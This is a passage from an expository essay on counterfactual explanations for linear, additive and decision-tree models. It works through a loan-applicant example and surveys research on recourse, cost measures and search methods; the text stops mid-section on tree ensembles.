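# Answering what-if questions about linear models, decision trees and small neural networks

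## What a what-if question asks, and what it takes to answer one

A counterfactual explanation states a change to a model's input that would have changed its output, usually the smallest such change. The standard example is a loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) imagine a bank telling a customer that it turned her down because her annual income was £30,000, and that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The second part of that message is the counterfactual. It doesn't explain how the bank's model works, but the customer can still use it to check whether the income figure is right, dispute the decision, or come back when she earns more.

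Several claims, some much better supported than others, make up the common view that small linear models and decision trees are well suited to what-if questions and neural networks are not.

For what-if questions, a trained model is a function. Training fixes the numbers inside it, so the same input always produces the same output. The input is a list of features, such as a person's income and debts. The output is usually a score, which becomes a decision when compared with a threshold. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, write the model as a function f from lists of features to the decisions 0 and 1. The counterfactuals for an input x are all the inputs for which f gives the other decision. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches.

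Suppose a lender records three features of each applicant: annual income and outstanding debt, both in tens of thousands, and the number of past defaults. An applicant who earns 40,000, owes 20,000 and has defaulted once is the point (4, 2, 1). The lender tries four models on her, which are a sparse linear model (a weighted sum of a few features, compared with a threshold), a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests), an ensemble of many such trees, and a small neural network. All four output a refusal.

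### Two questions about one function

The applicant can ask a forward question about what the output would be if she made a particular change, such as paying off half her debt and so changing her inputs to (4, 1, 1). She can also ask a reverse question, which starts from the output she wants, such as what is the smallest change that would get her approved.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, treated these as separate tests of an explanation. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what has to change to get a different one. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) make the same distinction in *Questioning the AI*, for which they built a bank of questions that users ask about AI products and took it to 20 design practitioners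 at IBM. Their "What if" is the forward question and their "How to be that" is the reverse one. They add "How to still be this", which covers how far an input can move before the output changes.

One run of the model at (4, 1, 1) settles the forward question. No single run settles the reverse question, because its answer is also a claim about every cheaper change, namely that none of them would have worked. That makes it an optimisation problem:

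minimise cost(x, x′) over all permitted x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the applicant as she is, x′ is the changed input and y′ is the output she wants. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, set this form beside the one that Wachter and colleagues actually computed with, which replaces the strict condition by a penalty:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

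The left-hand term grows as the output gets further from the target, and d grows as x′ gets further from the original input. The computer looks for the x′ with the lowest total, raises the weight λ, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The search can stop at an x′ whose total is lower than that of nearby points but not the lowest overall, so they ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

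"Close enough" allows the new score to miss the target slightly. On a small network that scores diabetes risk, Wachter and colleagues asked for inputs with a score of 0.5, and the changed inputs they report have scores of 0.51. That hardly matters for a risk score, but it might for a loan, since an applicant who lands just short of the threshold still doesn't get one. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) therefore strictly requires the changed input to receive the wanted class, and separately measures how far past the threshold it lands.

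The search must also be limited to permitted values. In another of their experiments, Wachter and colleagues used data that codes race as 0 or 1, and the unrestricted search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0, which are not valid codes. They fixed this by running the search with the variable set to 0, then to 1, and keeping the closer of the two solutions. The loan applicant's number of defaults must likewise be restricted to whole numbers.

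Even a sensible value may be out of her reach. A lender might truthfully tell her that she would have got the loan with no past default, (4, 2, 0), but she cannot undo a default. Researchers use the word recourse only for changes that the affected person could make. The statement about (4, 2, 0) is still true, because it concerns the function f with the other features held fixed. It does not predict how her life would go. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) notes that this notion of a counterfactual is much looser than the one in the literature on causation.

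### What counts as a small change

The optimisation has no answer until someone chooses how to measure the size of a change. Three measures are common. L0 is the number of features that change. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, so a rise of 2 in income and a fall of 1 in debt give a total of 3. L2 is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

They can disagree completely. Suppose some model would approve the applicant at each of the following points.

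| New input | Features changed | Sum of absolute changes | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2, 1) | **1** | 3 | 3 |
| (6, 1.8, 1) | 2 | **2.2** | 2.01 |
| (5.2, 0.8, 1) | 2 | 2.4 | **1.70** |

The applicant's smallest change is to earn 30,000 more and do nothing else if we count the features changed. It is to earn 20,000 more and pay off 2,000 of debt if we add up the sizes of the changes, and to earn 12,000 more and pay off 12,000 if we use straight-line distance. Straight-line distance squares each change, which makes one large change count for more compared with two moderate ones, so minimizing it tends to spread the changes over several features. Minimizing the sum of absolute changes doesn't have this effect and often leaves most features unchanged, which is one reason Wachter and colleagues prefer it for explanations that people have to read.

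Units matter as much as the distance formula. Wachter and colleagues show this with a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, their entrance exam score (the LSAT) and their race. They asked what would give each student an average predicted grade. For a student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, plain squared distance gave a grade-point average of 8.4, about twice the top of the usual American scale, and an exam score of 20.6. Grade-point averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change of several points added little to the distance. With the same network, dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation gave a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1. Using absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical deviation from its median, left the grade-point average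 at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

Karimi and colleagues divide by the range of each feature instead. No divisor works in every case. For instance, the typical deviation from the median is zero whenever more than half the people share one value, as may well be true of past defaults, and dividing by it is then undefined. The loan example keeps its raw units, so one default counts as much as 10,000 of income or debt. This makes the arithmetic easy, but it is hard to defend as a measure of effort.

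Beretta (2026), in *Towards Realistic Models of Change*, doubts that any fixed measure of effort can be right for everybody, since effort depends on the person making the change. He proposes instead an interactive tool in which users alter the features themselves and see the resulting decisions. This in effect replaces the reverse question with a series of forward ones and leaves users to judge the effort. It suits someone who knows her own circumstances, but it does not guarantee that no easier change exists.

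### Three senses of "admitting" counterfactuals

We can answer a forward question about any model that runs by changing the input and running the model again. Verma and colleagues point out that access to a model's predictions is also enough to search for a counterfactual, however complex the model is. So if linear models and trees "admit" counterfactuals in some way that neural networks do not, "admit" must mean more than that such a search is possible. The word has at least three reasonable meanings, and a model can satisfy one without the others.

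It can mean that a person can predict the answer. The applicant or her loan officer looks at the model and works out, perhaps on paper, what a change would do without running it. Whether they can do this depends on the person as well as the model, and on the model's size. A weighted sum of three features is easy to work out, but even the small law-school network has 941 weights, too many for anyone to realistically work through by hand.

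It can also mean that a computer can find the smallest change quickly. With three features, a computer can try a fine grid of possible inputs. With 30 yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion possible inputs, and each further feature doubles the number. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) states the task as a yes-or-no question, the form complexity theorists use: given a model, an input and a number d, can changing at most d features change the output? A method answers this quickly if its work grows at a manageable rate as the model and the number of features grow.

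Finding a change that works is a weaker result than finding the smallest one. *RecourseBench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) puts 27 search methods into one framework and describes the families they belong to. Methods that use a logical or mathematical solver can guarantee the best answer, but their running time may grow exponentially on deep models. Methods that follow the model's gradient (the direction in which its score changes fastest) scale well, but they can end at inputs that are infeasible in practice, and Karimi and colleagues note that they do not guarantee finding the nearest counterfactual. Their own solver-based method returns a counterfactual and a distance below which none exists. An applicant needs that distance to know that a smaller change would not have worked.

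Finally, it can mean that one answer covers a known range of inputs. Running a model at (6, 2, 1) and getting an approval establishes nothing about (6.5, 2, 1), because the output could switch back in between. An answer that covers a range has the form "approval follows for every income above this figure, as long as debt and defaults stay where they are", and giving one requires knowing the shape of the function.

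Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, make part of this idea exact by distinguishing counterfactuals that hold whatever the other features are from weaker ones that need hold only while the other features stay the same. Their toy model picks an outing from the weather and a friend's favourite activity. On a mild day with a friend who likes climbing, it outputs the mountains. On a hot day it would output the beach, whatever the friend liked. On a freezing day it would output the cinema for a friend who likes climbing or reading, but the mountains for a skier. It is therefore correct to tell the climber that either hot or freezing weather would have changed the output, but the freezing counterfactual is weaker because it would fail if the friend's favourite activity also changed to skiing. Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing explanation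 methods produce the weaker kind.

They also prove that no method can always supply the stronger sort. For example, suppose a model has two yes-or-no features and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is "yes". Starting from (no, no), switching one feature to "yes" changes the output only if the other stays at "no", so no new value is enough by itself. The range an answer covers therefore usually has to include conditions on the unchanged features, and the practical issue is whether anyone can state them.

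### Where the criterion came from

The idea that a person should be able to predict a model's output is older than the idea of testing this by changing the input. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) called it simulatability, meaning that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. He noted that this could refer to the size of the whole model or to the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree, for example, may be enormous even though each path through it is short. He also did not treat any whole class of model as transparent, since a linear model with very many features, or a deep tree, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses the idea, limiting the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

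Wachter and colleagues thought it extremely hard to explain the inner workings of a modern network to a layperson, and argued that people affected by a decision could do without that explanation. Under their proposal, a computer searches for the answer to a what-if question and the person receives it in a sentence, whether or not anyone could have predicted it.

In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) proposed what-if questions as a better criterion than simulatability. They consider a model intelligible to the degree that a human user can predict how a change to a feature will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Anyone who can simulate a model can make these predictions by simulating it before and after the change, but a person can sometimes make them without being able to simulate the model. In Weld and Bansal's example, a simple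 model of the mood of a text may add up evidence from thousands of words. Nobody can do that sum by eye, so the model is not simulatable, but a reader can look up the weight of one word and see what leaving it out would do.

When the output is a decision, the reader needs the total score as well as the word's weight. The weight gives the change in the score, but whether that change flips the verdict from positive to negative depends on how close the total was to the threshold. Similarly, knowing how much an extra 10,000 of income adds to her score does not help a loan applicant much until she also knows how many points she is short.

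Researchers have since applied the criterion to explanations that language models write. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor guesses the model's answer to an altered question, first without the explanation and then with it, and the explanation gets credit only if the guesses improve.

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make the strongest claim about small models in their University of Tübingen textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They write that intrinsically interpretable models, meaning sparse linear models and decision trees, "support counterfactual evaluation by design". In a tree, they argue, one can change an attribute, take the other branch and understand every step. In a sparse linear model, one knows the effect of a change without computing the new output. A deep network has to be run again for each change, and its intermediate steps give no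 good intuition.

This is plausible as a claim about foreseeing answers, provided the models are small enough to meet Lipton's condition. But those examples are all forward questions. They don't show that the smallest change that would lead to approval is easy to find, or over what range an answer holds. Both depend on the details of each kind of model.

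## Sparse linear models: reading the answer from the weights

Suppose the lender's sparse linear model is

score = income − 1.5 · debt − 2 · defaults

and its output is an approval when the score is 0 or more. The applicant at (4, 2, 1) scores 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so she is one point short.

Write w for the list of weights, (1, −1.5, −2), and d for a change to the inputs. The score at x is w·x, meaning each weight times its feature, summed. It follows that

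w·(x + d) − w·x = w·d

The change in score doesn't depend on the starting point x. An extra 10,000 of income adds one point to any applicant's score, whatever they owe, so a feature's weight is enough to answer every forward question about that feature. If she pays off half her debt, her debt changes by −1 and her score by −1.5 × −1 = 1.5 points. She was one point short, so she would get the loan with half a point to spare.

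The weights also determine the range over which an answer holds. The model approves a loan whenever income is at least 1.5 times debt plus twice the number of defaults, and this inequality describes the entire decision boundary. With her current debt and defaults, the applicant gets the loan at any income of 50,000 or more. If her debt also changes, she can update the figure herself, because each extra 1,000 of debt raises the income she needs by 1,500.

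Logistic regression turns the score s into a probability, say of repayment, by the formula p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which traces an S-shaped curve. A given change in an input still moves the score by the same amount wherever it starts, but we need the starting score as well as the weight to calculate how far the probability will move. Adding one point to the score raises our applicant's probability from 27% to 50%, but raises the probability for someone with a score of −4 from 1.8% to only 4.7%.

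Decisions are simpler to work out than probabilities, because a higher score always means a higher probability, so any probability cut-off can be converted to a score cut-off. A 50% cut-off is a score of 0, and a 90% cut-off is a score of about 2.2, which would leave the applicant 3.2 points short. Clearing her whole debt adds only 3 points, so it would no longer be enough by itself under the stricter rule.

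### Finding the smallest change

For the reverse question, the applicant needs one more point. Changing any single feature can supply it: 10,000 more income, about 6,700 less debt, or one fewer default. If we measure the size of the change by the number of features changed, these three options tie. If we measure it by the sum of the absolute changes, the best option is to change only the feature with the largest weight, because each unit of it gains the most points. Here that means half a default fewer, which is meaningless because defaults come in whole numbers.

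Straight-line distance gives a different kind of answer. We want the shortest d for which w·d = −s, where s is the current score. The product w·d equals |w| times |d| times the cosine of the angle between them, so for a given length it is largest when d points in the same direction as w. The shortest d must therefore be a multiple of w. Writing d = t·w and substituting gives t·|w|² = −s, and so

d = −s · w / |w|²

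For the applicant, |w|² = 1 + 2.25 + 4 = 7.25, and d = (0.14, −0.21, −0.28). She would earn about 1,400 more, pay off about 2,100 and have about 0.28 fewer defaults. Every feature with a non-zero weight changes in proportion to its weight. This is useless as advice, but the length of d is still informative. It equals |s|/|w|, or 0.37, and no shorter change can work, feasible or not.

If she cannot change her past default, the same derivation with only income and debt gives (0.31, −0.46), or about 3,100 more in income and 4,600 less in debt.

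Yes-or-no features need another method, since they can only flip. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives a greedy one. It calculates how many points flipping each feature would gain, ignores the flips that would lose points, and makes the others in order, largest gain first, until the decision changes. Suppose someone is 4 points short and the available flips would gain 3, 2, 1.5 and 1. The largest flip gains only 3 points, but the largest two gain 5, so the answer is two flips.

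This is optimal because each flip's gain does not depend on the other flips, so the gains add up and the k largest have the largest total that any k flips can have. If they fall short, every other set of k flips falls short too.

Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, proved the same result for linear models that classify texts. The permitted change there is deleting words, and a word's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value in the document, such as how often it occurs. Their proof also covers logistic regression, because the S-shaped curve doesn't change the order of the scores.

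The greedy method takes much less computation than an exhaustive search. Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, tried an exhaustive search on a logistic regression that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. For one user, who had watched 34 films, the search took 117 minutes to find that removing six of them would change the output. For another, who had watched 151, it ran out of memory. Because the model is linear, sorting each user's films by weight would have made both searches unnecessary.

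However, the greedy method minimises the number of flips, not their total cost. Suppose again that someone is 4 points short. One flip would gain her 5 points at a cost of 5, and two others would gain 2 points each at a cost of 1 each. The greedy method picks the single flip, though the pair would also be enough, at a total cost of 2. Finding the set with the lowest total cost is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks items to reach a required total at the least cost, and no simple ordering of the items always solves it.

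### Restrictions on what can change

The formulas above ignore restrictions that most applicants face. An applicant cannot undo a past default, can gain a degree but not lose one, and can only hold a whole number of credit cards.

Rounding the unrestricted answer can miss the smallest change that is allowed. Suppose the applicant can pay off debt only in instalments of 5,000, her income can rise only in steps of 1,000, and her default stays as it is. If the total change is the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest unrestricted change to income and debt is to pay off about 6,700. Rounding that up to two instalments gives a total change of 1. But she could instead pay one instalment and earn 3,000 more, which gains 0.75 + 0.3 = 1.05 points with a total change of only 0.8.

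Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, solve such problems exactly by writing them as an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must take whole-number values. For each feature j that the person can change, we list the permitted changes a_jk and give each a cost c_jk in advance. A variable v_jk is 1 if we choose that change and 0 if we do not. The program is then

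minimise Σ c_jk · v_jk, subject to Σ w_j · a_jk · v_jk ≥ −s, with at most one v_jk equal to 1 for each feature j

The inequality requires the chosen changes to gain enough points together to make up the shortfall. Fixed features get no variables, and one-way features get a list of changes in one direction only. Because the costs are numbers in a table, they can follow any pattern, including one where each step is harder than the last.

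A standard solver either finds the easiest permitted change or proves that there is none. The proof matters because a change may still exist when a search merely fails to find one. In the experiments by Ustun and colleagues, the solver took less than a tenth of a second per person. To produce several options, they forbid the combination of features just changed and solve again, and they call the resulting list a flipset. For one person whom a credit model turned down, the options included raising the latest payment from $0 to $790, or increasing the number of months with a zero balance in the last six from one to four.

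These running times are better than theory would suggest. *Hard to Explain* (2024) proves that one extra linear condition on which inputs count as realistic can make the smallest-change question NP-hard even for a linear model. This means the question is at least as hard as a large family of search problems for which no fast general method is known. But NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and solvers have improved. Vidal and Ferry (2026) report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that better algorithms and hardware together have made the best solvers between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s.

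Ustun and colleagues also avoid the problem of units by measuring a change by how many percentiles of the population it moves a person through. For some purposes, they take the largest such shift among the features. A minimum of 0.25 then means that every change that works moves at least one feature by at least 25 percentiles. Unless an expert adjusts the figures, this assumes that a percentile of income is as hard to gain as a percentile of any other feature.

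They used the program to audit credit models on three datasets. On the first, which covers 30,000 credit card holders, they trained several logistic regressions with increasingly strong penalties on the size of the weights, the usual way to push weights to zero and make a model sparse. Strengthening the penalty had little effect on accuracy but greatly reduced recourse. With weak penalties, everyone the model turned down could reverse the decision through some permitted change. Some people lost that option when the penalty was strong, and for those who still had it, the median change needed rose from 20 percentiles to 39.

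The sparser models had dropped features that people could change and kept one they could not, a record of ever having missed a payment. Ustun and colleagues do not claim that sparsity always has this effect. They suggest replacing the feature with a record of *recent* missed payments, which a person can eventually clear. The same change would help our loan applicant, whose default lowers her score by two points for life.

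For the second audit, they trained one model on a full sample of borrowers and another on the same sample without anyone under 35. Among the young adults each model turned down, the median cost of recourse was 14 percentiles under the full model and 66 under the other, so approval was much harder for young people to get when the training data left them out. In the third audit, on 1,000 German loan records, they withheld gender from the model and still found that the cost of recourse could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk.

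In the second audit, the flipset for a 28-year-old who had never been 60 to 89 days late with a payment includes being that late once. This is a correct answer about the model, whose weight on that kind of lateness is +0.85, but it is bad advice. A weight reflects whatever else goes together with its feature in the data, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if the person acted on it.

Flipsets also don't account for other features changing in the meantime, so somebody may make the listed change and still be refused. Ustun and colleagues suggest naming the features that must not change, or asking for a slightly larger change as a buffer. The buffer is easy to calculate in a linear model. If the applicant expects to borrow another 2,000 before she reapplies, she needs 0.3 points more, or 3,000 of extra income.

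### What sparsity adds, and where it stops helping

A change d moves the score by w·d whether the model has three weights or a hundred thousand. But when the model is sparse, a person can do the whole sum and check every route to approval, which she must do to be sure she has found the easiest one.

Reading the answer from the weights becomes impossible with thousands of features. Martens and Provost trained a linear model to detect adult content on web pages, using a vocabulary of 73,730 words, and it classified 96% of test pages correctly. People usually try to understand such a model by reading the words with the largest weights. Here, the top words were "welcome" and "enter", apparently because many adult sites have an entrance page, and the word "xxx" was not even in the top 10,000. Yet for more than half of the pages that the model flagged, a computer could find fewer than two dozen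 words whose deletion changed the output, although nobody could have predicted those words from the weights.

A model with few weights can also be hard to predict if several of its features depend on the same fact. Suppose the lender adds the ratio of debt to income as a fourth feature, with a weight of −4. A rise in income now changes two features. For our applicant, an extra 10,000 lowers the ratio from 0.5 to 0.4 and adds 1.4 points to the score in total. For someone who earns 10,000 and owes 20,000, the same raise lowers the ratio from 2 to 1 and adds 5 points. The model is still linear in its four features, but it is no longer linear in income, so the applicant can't work out the effect of a raise from the weight on income alone.

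The German credit model that Ustun and colleagues trained has a milder case of this. It has one feature for a current account balance of at least 0 and another for a balance of at least 200, with weights of −0.32 and +0.25. If an applicant goes from an overdraft to a balance of 300, both features switch on and the score falls by 0.07. Someone who read only the second weight would expect it to rise.

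In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that sparsity should be measured for each decision rather than by the number of features in the model. For example, a person may be refused a large loan simply for having no credit history, whatever else the model takes into account. Their proposed measure, the Sparse Explanation Value, is the smallest number of the person's features that must be set to the values of a reference point to change the decision. The reference point can be, for example, the average of the people who got the other decision.

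Suppose the typical approved applicant earns 60,000, owes 10,000 and has never defaulted. Moving our applicant's income alone to 60,000 would gain 2 points, more than she needs, so her value is 1. In a linear model we can always compute this value with the greedy method, because each feature either moves to its reference value or stays, and the gains add.

Even when the value is low, the change can be large. Our applicant needs an income of 50,000, but the reference point's income is 60,000. In *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024), Sun, Wang and Rudin give the example of a 21-year-old who would have got a loan if her credit history were 15 years long instead of 3. Only one feature changes, but she would have had to start borrowing at age six. They reduce the problem by using several reference points, each typical of a different group, and comparing each person with the nearest one. They also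 add a term to the training objective that penalises decisions needing more than one change. In their experiments, this often reduced the value to 1 for most or all of the people concerned, with little or no loss of accuracy.

This keeps explanations short, and it works for boosted trees and neural networks as well as for linear models. But it does not let people foresee what the model will do, because they learn which feature matters for them only after a computer has found it.

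### Curves in place of weights

Straight lines are a poor fit for many features. An additive model keeps the sum but gives each feature a curve f_j in place of a weight:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

Here β₀ is a constant. If feature j changes from a to b, the score changes by f_j(b) − f_j(a), whatever the other features' values are. The effect now depends on the feature's starting value, so a person has to read two values off the graph of f_j instead of multiplying the change by a weight.

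Suppose the lender's income curve rises by one point per 10,000 up to 50,000 and is flat after that. Our applicant can still gain the point she needs by earning 10,000 more. An otherwise identical applicant with two defaults is 3 points short, and the graph shows that no income will be enough for him. To adapt the integer program, we only need to replace w_j · a_jk, the points gained by each permitted change, with the difference between the curve's heights before and after that change.

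Answers that cover a range need more care. "Approval at every income above 50,000" is safe only if the curve never falls again, and fitted curves sometimes fall after rising. Weld and Bansal discuss an additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict patients' risk of dying from pneumonia. The contribution of age is low and steady for young patients, climbs rapidly after 67, jumps at 86 and drops after 100. Weld and Bansal guess that doctors may treat patients less aggressively in their late eighties and more aggressively once they reach 100.

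The best-known finding from this model's graphs is that a history of asthma *lowers* the predicted risk of death, which doctors would find implausible. Caruana and colleagues went back to the data and concluded that asthma patients had probably done better because they typically got prompt, aggressive treatment for lung problems. The model was accurate on test data, but it could badly underestimate the risk to an asthmatic who had not had such care.

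The what-if answer, that removing asthma raises the predicted risk, could be read directly from the model. It was correct about the function but dangerously misleading about patients, much like the late payment in the flipset. A doctor could notice the problem because the asthma term had its own graph. An expert can also correct the model directly by setting that term to zero or redrawing a curve by hand. Another option is to add a feature for whether the patient has recently seen a lung specialist, and retrain.

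This model also has terms for pairs of features, which capture effects that separate curves cannot. One pair is age and cancer. Among cancer patients, younger ones are at higher risk, perhaps because people who develop cancer young tend to be critically ill. Weld and Bansal report that with a moderate number of meaningful features, models of this kind can match the accuracy of random forests and neural networks.

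But the pairs make what-if questions harder. To work out how a different age would change a patient's predicted risk, we have to read the age curve, then check whether she has cancer and read a second chart, and do the same for every other pair that includes age. Twenty features have 190 possible pairs. The full pneumonia model has 56 components, so even a doctor who understands each graph has a lot to keep track of.

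The proof behind the greedy method also fails with pairwise terms, because it assumes that the gain from each change does not depend on the others. Suppose switching either of two yes-or-no features to "yes" by itself loses 1 point, but a pairwise term adds 5 points when both are "yes". An applicant who is 3 points short and has "no" for both could get the loan by switching both, for a net gain of 3 points. The greedy method would never find this, because it discards each switch for losing a point.

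## Decision trees: searching the leaves, and why adding trees makes the search hard

In an additive model, the effect of one feature can depend on another only if someone adds a pairwise term. Decision trees normally have this dependence, because each test applies only to the inputs that reach it. The lender's tree first tests whether the applicant has at least one default.

- With at least one default, it approves if debt is at most 1.5, and otherwise only if income is at least 7.
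- With no defaults, it approves if income is at least 3.

Our applicant at (4, 2, 1) has a default, owes more than 15,000 and earns less than 70,000, so the tree refuses her.

To answer a forward question, she changes the values and follows one path through the tree. If she pays off half her debt, she is at (4, 1, 1). She still has a default, but her debt is now below 1.5, so the tree approves her after two tests. If she instead raises her income from 40,000 to 60,000, she ends at the same leaf as before. The output stays the same until her income reaches 70,000, then jumps. In the linear model, every extra 10,000 brought her a point closer to approval. With the tree, someone who tried only raises of up to 20,000 would wrongly conclude that income doesn't matter.

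The direction of an effect can also differ between branches. Under this tree, someone who earns 20,000, owes 10,000 and has one default gets the loan, while an otherwise identical person with no defaults does not. This can easily happen in a tree because training fits each branch to a different group of people. A linear model can't behave this way, since its weight on defaults has the same sign for everyone.

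### Every leaf is a box

The tests on the path to a leaf limit the feature values. Together, these limits define a box in the space of inputs, and every input in the box reaches that leaf. The lender's tree has three approving leaves.

| Income | Debt | Defaults | Nearest point to (4, 2, 1) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | at most 1.5 | at least 1 | (4, 1.5, 1) | **0.5** |
| at least 7 | above 1.5 | at least 1 | (7, 2, 1) | 3 |
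| at least 3 | any | 0 | (4, 2, 0) | 1 |

Measured by the sum of the absolute changes, the smallest change is to pay off 5,000 of debt. The first row also gives the range over which this answer holds. As long as she has at least one default, she gets the loan with any debt up to 15,000, whatever she earns.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2021) describes the general form of this method. Any input that gets the wanted output lies in a leaf with that output, so we can find the nearest point in each such leaf and keep the closest one. To find the nearest point in a box, we take each feature separately and move its value to the closer limit if it is outside the limits. This is the same as taking the median of the current value and the two limits. For income in the second leaf, the median of 4, 7 and infinity is 7.

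Within a leaf, the nearest point is the same whether we count the changed features, add up the sizes of the changes or use straight-line distance. The choice between leaves can still depend on the measure, although Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada state that the last two give the same final answer. Suppose reaching one leaf requires raising income by 3, and reaching another requires raising income by 2 and cutting debt by 2. The first leaf is nearer if we add up the changes (3 against 4), but the second is nearer in straight-line distance (2.83 against 3).

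Restrictions on single features are easy to handle. If the applicant cannot undo her default, we drop the third leaf. If she can pay off debt only in instalments, we take the nearest permitted value inside the limits. We can choose each feature's value separately because each feature has its own limits inside a box. In the linear model, every feature contributed to the same total, so rounding could miss the best combination of changes.

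The method also produces a list of options without extra computation, because it finds one in each approving leaf. These options tend to involve different kinds of change, because the boxes usually lie far apart. If the applicant wants a safety margin, we can shrink every box slightly before searching it.

The work of searching a tree grows with its number of leaves. A tree with at most five tests on any path has at most 32 leaves. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023), also by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, reports that single trees rarely have more than several hundred leaves.

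### Working from the leaves up

We can also find the smallest number of changes without listing the boxes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* does this for yes-or-no features by calculating a number m(u) for every node u, starting at the bottom. It is the fewest features that must change for an input arriving at u to end at a leaf with the wanted output. A leaf with the wanted output gets 0, and any other leaf gets infinity. For every other node,

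m(u) = min( m(child on the applicant's side), 1 + m(other child) )

The 1 is the price of changing the feature that u tests.

The lowest test in the lender's tree is whether income is at least 7. The applicant's side leads to a refusal and the other side to an approval, which she can reach with one change, so m = 1. At the debt test above it, she can switch to the approving leaf with one change or stay on her side for a total of 0 + 1, so m = 1 again. On the no-defaults branch, her income already passes the test, so m = 0. At the top test, staying on her side takes 1 change and switching takes 1 + 0. One change is therefore enough, and all three approving leaves tie.

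To minimise the total cost instead, we replace each 1 with the cost of passing that test, which is 3 for income, 0.5 for debt and 1 for the default. The numbers from the bottom up are then 3, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which matches the table. The calculation visits each node once. It also works for diagrams in which branches rejoin, where there can be far more paths than nodes.

However, the proof assumes that no path tests the same feature twice. Suppose someone has an income of 4, and a path requires an income of at least 5 and, further down, at least 7. Adding the raises needed for each test gives 1 + 3 = 4, although a single raise of 3 passes both. Trees with numerical features often repeat tests, so a program for them has to track each feature's limits along the path, and these limits define the leaf's box.

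### Trees that test weighted sums

An oblique tree tests a weighted sum of features at each node rather than a single feature. The lender's linear model is an oblique tree with one test, income − 1.5 · debt − 2 · defaults ≥ 0. With more tests, each leaf is a region with flat, slanted sides.

Every test involves several features, so the nearest point of such a region can't be found one feature at a time. Minimising the sum of absolute changes within a leaf is a linear program, and minimising the squared straight-line distance is a quadratic program. Both are standard problems that solvers handle quickly, so Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada solve one for each leaf with the wanted output and keep the best result.

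Categorical features such as occupation make the problem harder. The method gives each possible value a variable that must be 0 or 1, with exactly one variable per feature equal to 1. This turns the search in each leaf into a mixed-integer program, much like the integer program for linear models. When Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada instead allowed fractions and rounded at the end, they found that the result could be far from the best answer or fail to produce the wanted output.

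They describe the running time as a few milliseconds per person, but their measurements range from 2 to 810 milliseconds for oblique trees and up to 140 for ordinary ones. The slowest case was an oblique tree for census data with many categories. Even that is fast enough for a user to see the answer, add a restriction and try again.

They illustrate this with a 25-year-old machine operator whom the census tree classifies as earning less than $50,000. Their three answers are exact, but none is much use as advice. Without restrictions, the smallest change altered his race and native country. With race, country and sex fixed, it gave him a vocational degree, a spouse in the armed forces and one hour less work per week. When they also fixed his education, marital status and family relationship, it moved him to a federal job in the armed forces and made tiny changes to his capital gains and losses.

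Oblique trees usually have far fewer leaves than ordinary trees, so a computer has fewer regions to search. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada report that oblique trees trained with a newer method have accuracy comparable to that of the best classifiers. But a person has more trouble following an oblique tree, because every node requires working out a weighted sum, and the effect of a raise depends on how far each sum is from its threshold.

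### How far a person can follow a tree

A person can answer a forward question about an ordinary tree in no more steps than there are tests on the longest path. If the current path does not test the changed feature, the input must end at the same leaf, so there is nothing to work out. For example, an applicant with no defaults can see at once that the lender's tree does not test her debt.

Answering the reverse question requires looking at every approving leaf, and the number of leaves can double with each level. Three levels give at most 8 leaves, few enough to check on paper, but ten levels can give 1,024.

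Repeated tests of the same feature make even a single path harder to follow. If a path requires an income of at least 2, below 9, at least 4 and below 7, the first two tests are redundant. A computer can remove redundant tests in advance, which reduces ten tests on three features to at most three ranges that are much easier to read. But someone who reads the tree as drawn has to remember the tightest limits so far. If a raise changes the result of the first income test, the later tests on the old path become irrelevant and the reader has to follow a new branch. Only experiments can measure how often people do this correctly.

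### Three trees and a vote

In a random forest, the trees vote or average their results, while boosted trees add up scores. Suppose the lender uses three trees with one test each, and approves an application if at least two of them do:

- income at least 5
- debt at most 1
- no defaults

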